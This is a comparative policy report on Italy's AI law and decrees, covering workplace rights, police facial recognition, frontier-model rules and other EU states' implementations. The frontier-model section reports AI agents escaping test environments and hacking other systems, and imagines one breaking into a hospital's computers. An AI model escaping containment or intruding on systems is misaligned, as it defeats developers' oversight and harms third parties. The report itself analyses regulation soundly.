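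CGIL wanted the law to list the freedom to join a union among the rights that workplace AI must respect, rather than rely on general principles. It cited rulings in Bologna, Palermo and Turin in which judges found that the software organising food deliveries had discriminated against riders who joined strikes.

*Nota in merito al disegno di legge contenente disposizioni e deleghe* (2025), submitted for the same day of hearings, was more favourable to the bill. It mostly approved of the rules on health and the courts, but it too asked for unions and employers to have seats on the labour observatory, and it warned that having two national authorities could lead to disputes over competence.

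Decree 179/2026 later gave workers more rights, but mainly individual ones. Under Article 40 of the draft, a person with real and autonomous power must make the final decision, and a worker can ask for an intelligible explanation of AI's role and the main factors used. Garante Privacy suggested extending the ban on purely automated decisions to evaluations that significantly affect someone's job. A poor automated rating can lead to a dismissal months later, even if a manager signs the dismissal letter.

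Numerico asked why the article protects only workers, when software also helps to decide who gets welfare, credit or insurance. She argued that such decisions often involve conflicting interests and have no mathematically best answer. A programme for homeless people, for example, has to choose which group to help first and whether to aim for short-term or long-term benefits. An algorithm can make those choices explicit, but somebody still has to take political responsibility for them. This is a good argument for leaving the final decision to a person, as the decree does for employment. It is less convincing as a case against using software to prepare the decision, since people can challenge an explicit trade-off more easily than a hidden one.

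### Facial recognition by the police

Decree 160/2026 caused a much louder political dispute, mostly over real-time remote biometric identification, which means comparing the faces of people in a public place with a database while they are still there. The AI Act bans the police from doing this unless national law allows it, and then only for a few purposes, such as finding a kidnapping victim, preventing a terrorist attack or locating a suspect in certain serious crimes. A court or an independent authority must normally authorise each use in advance. In urgent cases the police can start without authorisation, but they must request it within 24 hours, and stop and delete the data if it is refused.

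Italy could therefore have kept the ban by doing nothing. The government chose to use the exception, in a draft that reached the Senate on 24 June 2026 (Senato della Repubblica, *Atto del Governo n. 418*, 2026). Padella (2026), in *AI Act all'italiana*, an essay for the think tank Centro per la Riforma dello Stato, objected that the draft gave the police these tools without effective control by judges.

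Much of the argument in July was about urgent cases. According to Libero 24x7's *Riconoscimento facciale e IA, il governo accelera e si accende lo scontro*, the police could switch on a real-time facial recognition system after telling prosecutors orally, and request authorisation within 24 hours. The 24-hour limit comes from the AI Act. The oral notice was more troubling because it leaves little for a judge to check afterwards.

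*Osservazioni e raccomandazioni in materia di utilizzo di intelligenza artificiale* (2026), a memorandum to the Chamber of Deputies, criticised the oral procedure and called for an annual report to parliament on how the police use these systems. It also recommended removing drug trafficking from the crimes for which real-time identification is allowed. The AI Act lists that crime but lets countries adopt stricter rules, so Italy was free to leave it out.

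The memorandum mainly criticised Article 10 of the draft, on facial recognition of people entering places or events with public-order needs, such as football matches, and called on parliament to delete it. Under Article 10, the police would identify people afterwards from recordings, so the AI Act's ban on real-time use does not apply. But the Act also forbids the police to use retrospective identification in an untargeted way, with no link to a crime, a real threat or a missing person. The police can meet this requirement if they film everyone at a stadium gate and later search for one violent fan, but not if they run every face through a database just in case.

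The cabinet changed the text before approving it on 4 August. *Riconoscimento facciale e intelligenza artificiale, più garanzie. Tutto il decreto* (Vinciguerra, 2026) describes a warning from Brussels, a week of friction between the governing parties Fratelli d'Italia and Forza Italia, and fierce resistance from the opposition. The approved text kept its basic structure but added safeguards. *È stato approvato il decreto sul riconoscimento facciale, con qualche modifica* (Il Post, 2026) reports that the changes mostly concerned the collection of biometric data in public places.

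The central safeguard is judicial authorisation. NT+ Diritto reports that the police need it to use real-time identification, and may do so only in the cases the decree lists. il Giornale's *Via libera del governo al decreto sul riconoscimento facciale* (2026) adds that both a prosecutor and a judge check the request, that there are no permanent biometric archives and that images are deleted after seven days. The decree also bans biometric databases built by mass scraping of the web, although the AI Act already prohibits AI systems that do this with facial images.

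These changes address much of Padella's criticism, which predates them. They give less protection to people at large events, where cameras record everyone before any judge is involved. The Garante's supervision will matter most there, but the Garante says it is short of money.

### What the law says about frontier models

Law 132/2025 covers the research, development and use of AI "systems and models" (Article 1; Gazzetta Ufficiale, *Legge 23 settembre 2025, n. 132*, 2025). But it has almost no provisions specific to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, and its no-new-obligations clause prevents the law's principles from adding to their makers' duties.

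Italy had little room to do more, because the AI Act regulates these models in detail. All makers of general-purpose models must document them, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, with some exceptions for open-source models. The Act classes a smaller group of models as having "systemic risk", and presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations). The maker can contest the presumption, and the Commission can add models below the threshold.

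Makers of models with systemic risk must also test them, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave. They must assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 5 of the draft of Decree 179/2026 expressly preserves the AI Office's powers.

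The Commission enforces the AI Act's rules on models. Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that it plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, according to Reuters (December 2026). Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. ACN could help with evidence from Italy, but it could not open such a case under those rules, and Italy could not have given it that power.

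### What Italy could still have done

Other tools remained in national hands, and Italy used some of them.

| Matter | Could Italy act? | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Safety duties for model makers, and fines for breaking them | No, the AI Act and the Commission cover these | Left them to the EU |
| Compensation for harm | Yes, within EU product liability law | Decree 160/2026 helps victims of AI systems to sue |
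| Public procurement | Yes, within EU procurement law | Buyers may favour data centres in Italy and generative AI with high standards of security and transparency |
| Preparing for incidents | Yes | The draft of Decree 179/2026 provides for agreements between authorities on rapid response |
| Safety research | Yes | Authorities may sign research agreements with universities, without new money |

Italy did the most on compensation. Besides the presumed causal link, NT+ Diritto lists victims' access to the system's technical documentation, the option to sue in a court near their home, and a direct claim against the insurer. These rules help victims whether a frontier model or a simple scoring tool caused the harm.

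Procurement looks more like a missed opportunity. A ministry buying a chatbot could require safety test results or prompt notice of serious incidents as a condition of the contract. The law only allows buyers to prefer safer and more transparent products. Research is similar. The €1 billion in Article 23 is for buying stakes in companies, and no comparable sum goes to testing what their models can do.

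If an AI agent escaped from a developer's test and broke into an Italian hospital's computers, the hospital would report the intrusion to ACN under EU cybersecurity rules and any serious loss of patient data to the Garante. Prosecutors would struggle to use the ordinary crime of unauthorised access, which requires a person who intended it. Article 437-bis, the new crime of missing safeguards, would apply only if the agent counted as a high-risk system. ACN would depend on the Commission for the model's own safety tests. Even the Commission might face a dispute, because some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing, as The Next Web reported in October 2026.

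The only provision that deals closely with how developers build models, Article 49 of the draft of Decree 179/2026, extends trade-secret protection to model architectures, optimisation functions and training procedures if they meet the usual conditions for secrecy. The Commission can still demand information under the AI Act, but the provision could make companies less willing to share technical details with outside researchers.

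Few critics raised the testing or control of frontier models. CGIL came near the subject when it objected to ministries' agreements with big technology companies for public services and called for watermarks on AI-made content. The AI Act already requires providers to mark such content in a machine-readable way. Numerico urged early action on "digital companions", chatbots designed to please their users, to avoid repeating the slow response to social media. Both worried mainly about dependence on foreign companies and the effects on workers, children and public debate, and neither made testing or controlling frontier models a central demand.

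## Was Italy first, and how do Spain and other member states differ?

Denmark implemented the AI Act before Italy did, and Spain was earlier in setting up a dedicated AI supervisor, but Italy seems to be the only EU country that has put rules for so many sectors into a single AI law. Italy's government still presents the law as a first. When the cabinet gave the two decrees preliminary approval on 10 June 2026, Alfredo Mantovano, an under-secretary in the prime minister's office, said that they and Law 132/2025 made Italy the first nation with "organic", or systematic, national rules on AI (reported in Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*).

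### The claim to be first

Denmark's parliament passed its law implementing the EU AI Act on 8 May 2025, four months before Italy's final vote. PPC Land's *Denmark sets precedent with early AI Act implementation legislation* calls Denmark the first member state to adopt such a law. Lex Mundi's *AI Legislative Guide* lists it as Act No. 467 of 14 May 2025, in force from 2 August 2025, the EU's deadline for naming authorities. Law 132/2025 entered into force ten weeks after that deadline. AI-Regulation.com's *EU AI Act implementation* places Denmark only among the first, but Denmark was still ahead of Italy. Bokszczanin-Gołaś is therefore wrong to call the Italian law "the First National Implementation Act" in the title of her article.

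The gap between Denmark and Italy is wider for enforcement. Denmark's act already contained penalties, while Italy introduced its penalties only in October 2026, with Decree 179/2026. By then Germany also had an implementing act.

Still, Italy was early by EU standards. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (Pinto, 2025) reported that some member states had not formally designated their authorities a week before the August 2025 deadline. The following month, Cullen International's *EU AI Act implementation* (2025) found that, of 18 EU countries surveyed, only Denmark and Italy had a national AI law.

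Spain has the best claim to the first dedicated AI supervisor. Royal Decree 729/2023 approved the statute of AESIA, the Spanish Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence, in August 2023, about ten months before the EU adopted the AI Act. The agency started work later, and in April 2026 its director described it as only a year old.

Italy's claim to be first is strongest when it is based on the breadth of its law. The Danish act covers supervisors and sanctions and makes no material change to the rules on AI itself, according to the law firm Bird & Bird. Other countries regulated particular uses of AI before Italy did, but in separate laws. Spain gave workers' representatives a right to information about workplace algorithms in 2021. In 2023 France authorised a trial of AI video surveillance for the Paris Olympics, and in 2024 it extended its criminal law to deepfakes.

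Mantovano's word "organic" is therefore a fair description within the EU. But the statement was premature because the decrees were not yet final, and "first nation" is too broad, since South Korea's parliament had passed a general AI law in December 2024.

### Spain's bill

The Spanish cabinet approved a first draft of its AI bill on 11 March 2025 and chose an urgent procedure. But the text took more than a year to return to the cabinet, which sent it to parliament on 26 May 2026 as a bill on the "good use and governance" of AI. In August 2026 it was still before the economy committee of the Congress of Deputies, the lower house. A few provisions, on police biometrics and elections, have the status of organic law and need an absolute majority in the Congress.

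Bokszczanin-Gołaś calls Spain's bill the most ambitious departure from the EU minimum, but her main example is wrong. She says the bill creates a duty to label AI-generated content, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The press release she cites, Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública's *El Gobierno da luz verde al anteproyecto de ley* (2025), attributes the labelling rule to the AI Act and gives a much lower fine for breaking it.

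The full text of the bill, Congreso de los Diputados' *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza* (2026), confirms this. Articles 17 and 21 set no labelling standard of their own. They penalise breaches of the labelling duties in Article 50 of the AI Act. The maximum fines depend on the class of breach:

- **Prohibited practices**, such as social scoring: €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.
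- **Other very serious breaches**, meaning failure to report a serious incident such as a death: €15 million or 3%.
- **Serious breaches**, including unlabelled deepfakes and most failures with high-risk systems: €7.5 million or 1%.
- **Minor breaches**, such as giving a supervisor incomplete information: €500,000 or 0.5%.

The limit is the higher figure for large companies and the lower figure for small and medium-sized ones. An offender can halve the fine by admitting responsibility and paying early.

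These limits make Spain look fairly lenient. The AI Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for breaches of its transparency duties, while Spain would cap the fine for an unlabelled deepfake at €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. The government also dropped the 2025 draft's minimum fines and its 2% limit for serious breaches.

Public bodies would get warnings and orders to correct the problem instead of fines, an exemption that the AI Act permits. This matters most for the police. If they search recordings for a suspect's face without the necessary authorisation, the bill treats it as a minor breach. Unauthorised real-time identification is a serious breach, but the force would still only receive a warning. Individual officers could face disciplinary action. Unlike Italy's Decree 160/2026, the bill has no procedure for authorising real-time identification.

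The bill is also partly out of date. In May 2026 the EU agreed to ban AI systems that generate sexual deepfakes, at Spain's initiative, according to Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública's *El Gobierno aprueba el proyecto de ley que garantizará una supervisión humana* (2026). Article 14 lists only the AI Act's original eight prohibited practices. Unless parliament updates the list, Spain would have no fine for breaking the new ban.

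### What Spain would add to the AI Act

The bill has no equivalent of Italy's clause ruling out new obligations, but its non-binding preamble describes it as adding no requirements to those of the EU regulation. This seems accurate for companies. The bill creates no new crimes and has no rules like those in Law 132/2025 for doctors, lawyers and other professions.

The real additions concern central government. Each state body would have to appoint an AI delegate to advise on projects and compliance. The state would also keep an inventory of all the AI systems it uses in electronic administrative procedures, not just the high-risk ones. Someone refused a grant could then more easily find out whether software had played a part in the decision.

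The inventory could be limited, however. Entries need only give the system's category and the companies and public bodies behind it. The exceptions include systems for defence, cybersecurity and fraud detection, and the fraud detection exception covers some of the systems most likely to harm people wrongly suspected of cheating. The duty also applies only to the central state, while regional governments run most Spanish hospitals and schools.

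Spain already goes further than Italy on employment in one respect, through a law that is not mainly about AI. Law 12/2021 requires companies to tell workers' representatives about the parameters, rules and instructions behind algorithms that affect decisions on hiring or working conditions. If the employer in Milan also used its CV-screening software in Madrid, it would have to disclose this information there even if a manager made every final decision, whereas the Italian duty covers only fully automated systems.

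### Who would supervise AI in Spain

AESIA would be the default authority. It would supervise AI in employment, education and critical infrastructure, along with the labelling rules and anything the bill does not assign elsewhere. The other tasks go to existing bodies:

- The data protection agency, AEPD, and its regional counterparts would take migration and many biometric systems.
- The General Council of the Judiciary, which governs the courts, would take policing and justice.
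- Banco de España and CNMV, the securities regulator, would take credit scoring by the firms they already supervise, and the insurance directorate would take life and health insurance.
- Product regulators would keep products such as machinery, toys and medical devices, even when these contain AI.

In Spain, as in Italy, a bank that used AI for both lending and hiring would deal with three authorities: Banco de España, AESIA and AEPD. But Spanish firms could send all complaints and enquiries to a single desk at AESIA, which would forward each case within ten working days.

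La Moncloa's *Buen uso y gobernanza de la IA* (2026), the government's presentation of the bill, calls AESIA the "arbiter" of this system, which overstates its authority. AESIA would chair a joint committee of supervisors, but the committee's decisions would not bind the judges' council or independent authorities such as AEPD. AESIA would have more influence over product regulators, because it could take over their AI inspections if they reported a lack of money, staff or equipment.

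The bill gives AESIA no power over the makers of general-purpose models either. Article 3 confusingly includes these companies in the law's scope, but the preamble excludes breaches that only the European Commission can supervise. Spain is therefore in much the same position as Italy on frontier models.

### Is AESIA more independent than Italy's agencies?

AESIA is based in A Coruña and belongs to the digital ministry's administration. Its director, Gago Fernández, told a parliamentary committee on 30 April 2026 that the agency had answered more than 700 enquiries and was monitoring the market for unlawful systems (Congreso de los Diputados, 2026). It was advising Armenia, Turkey, Ukraine and Moldova on AI rules and was due to help Poland and Lithuania. It also had a group of unpaid experts studying disinformation and the gender gap in AI.

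Gago Fernández said AESIA had found no prohibited practice in Spain, and took this to mean the law was working. This is weak evidence of compliance, since a young agency can easily miss violations. AESIA also cannot yet fine anyone under the AI Act, although the prohibitions already apply. Parliament must first pass the bill, because in Spain only a statute can define offences and set fines, as the ministry's 2026 press release explains.

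Spain's most concrete contribution so far is probably practical help for companies. In December 2024, well before the EU required a sandbox, the government invited applications for one that would take up to 12 high-risk systems. It planned to turn the lessons from the sandbox into technical guides. The new bill would replace it with a permanent sandbox under AESIA.

At the April hearing an opposition deputy asked how many people worked at AESIA and whether they had technical backgrounds. The bill sets no budget or staff numbers. It promises sufficient resources, but leaves them to a later law that would reorganise the agency.

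The same later law is supposed to make AESIA independent. It would have to protect the agency from outside instructions, make senior appointments transparent, and give its leaders fixed terms and protection against arbitrary dismissal. The government must start work on this law within six months of the bill entering into force, but parliament has no deadline to pass it. AESIA already exists, but much of its autonomy is still only planned. Bokszczanin-Gołaś calls it a "proposed" agency and credits it with substantial autonomy and dedicated funding, on the model of data protection authorities.

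The rules on elections suggest that the government knows the present arrangement is inadequate. The AI Act requires especially independent supervision of AI that could influence voters. The 2025 draft gave this task to the central electoral board. The 2026 bill gives it to AESIA, but only once the agency's new legal status takes effect.

For now, AESIA does not look more independent than AgID or ACN. It depends on a ministry, while the two Italian agencies answer to the prime minister. Spain's notifying authority is even closer to the government, since it is a department of the digital ministry. The main difference is that Spain has committed in writing to making its chief AI supervisor independent, while Italy's decree contains no similar commitment for its two agencies. Italy is ahead on powers because ACN can already impose fines.

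### Denmark, Germany, France and Poland

**Denmark** made its Agency for Digital Government the notifying authority, the main market surveillance authority and the contact point with the EU. The data protection authority and the court administration have smaller roles. The agency sits under a ministry and also promotes digital public services, so the objection that Italy's AgID both promotes and supervises AI could apply to it too. Danish law treats breaches of the AI Act as criminal offences, but the penalties are only financial.

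**Germany** missed the August 2025 deadline, and its government was still consulting on a draft that autumn, according to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge. Germany's implementing act, dated 28 July 2026, names the authorities, promotes innovation and sandboxes, and sets penalties. The main supervisor is the Federal Network Agency, which already regulates telecoms and energy.

An August 2026 dossier from Spain's Congreso de los Diputados, *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza* (2026), reports that the German act already takes account of the Digital Omnibus. The delay thus helped Germany avoid the kind of timing mismatch that Italy's crime of missing safeguards created.

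Bokszczanin-Gołaś describes an earlier German draft under a different name. One of her references is a general market surveillance law from the Bundestag term that ended in 2021, so it cannot have implemented an act the EU adopted in 2024.

**France** is using regulators it already has. Bokszczanin-Gołaś presents the data protection authority, CNIL, as the main channel, but her footnote also lists the consumer protection directorate (DGCCRF), the audiovisual regulator, the cybersecurity agency and a centre of digital expertise. The footnote is closer to the French plan, which divides the work among several bodies and has DGCCRF coordinate them. This could suit companies that already know their regulator, but it also creates the risk critics see in Italy, that regulators will give overlapping instructions.

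The French rules are part of a large bill that adapts many areas of law to EU legislation. The bill was still in parliament in August 2026, and the Senate has approved a version that would let the government adopt the remaining measures itself. France had already created deepfake offences in the separate 2024 law, so Italy was not the first in this group to do so.

**Poland's** draft law would create a Commission for the Development and Security of Artificial Intelligence. Its members would have fixed terms, which would protect them better than the heads of ordinary government agencies. However, Bokszczanin-Gołaś notes that the draft does not guarantee the commission its own funding. She describes the text as mainly about supervision, with no detailed rules for health or work, and still treats it as a government draft in 2026.

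Ireland also named its authorities before Italy did, by regulation in July 2025. In June 2026, a bill to create an AI office that would be independent by law reached the Irish parliament. This plan is closer to what Italian critics wanted than anything in force in Denmark or Italy.

| Country | Legal act and date | Main supervisor | Duties beyond the AI Act | New crimes | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
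| Italy | Law 132/2025 (September 2025) and two decrees (2026) | ACN | Rules for doctors, professionals, public offices and courts | Harmful deepfakes; missing safeguards | In force |
| Spain | Bill on the good use and governance of AI (May 2026) | AESIA | AI inventory and delegates in central government | None in the bill | In committee, August 2026 |
| Denmark | Act No. 467 (May 2025) | Agency for Digital Government | No material additions | Criminal fines for breaches of the AI Act | In force since August 2025 |
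| Germany | Implementing act (July 2026) | Federal Network Agency | Mainly supervision, sandboxes and penalties | None reported | Adopted |
| France | Bill adapting French law to EU law | Several existing regulators, with DGCCRF coordinating | Mainly adapts existing laws | Deepfake offences, in a separate 2024 law | In parliament, August 2026 |
| Poland | Draft act on AI systems | New AI commission | No detailed sector rules | None reported | Government draft, on the latest account from 2026 |
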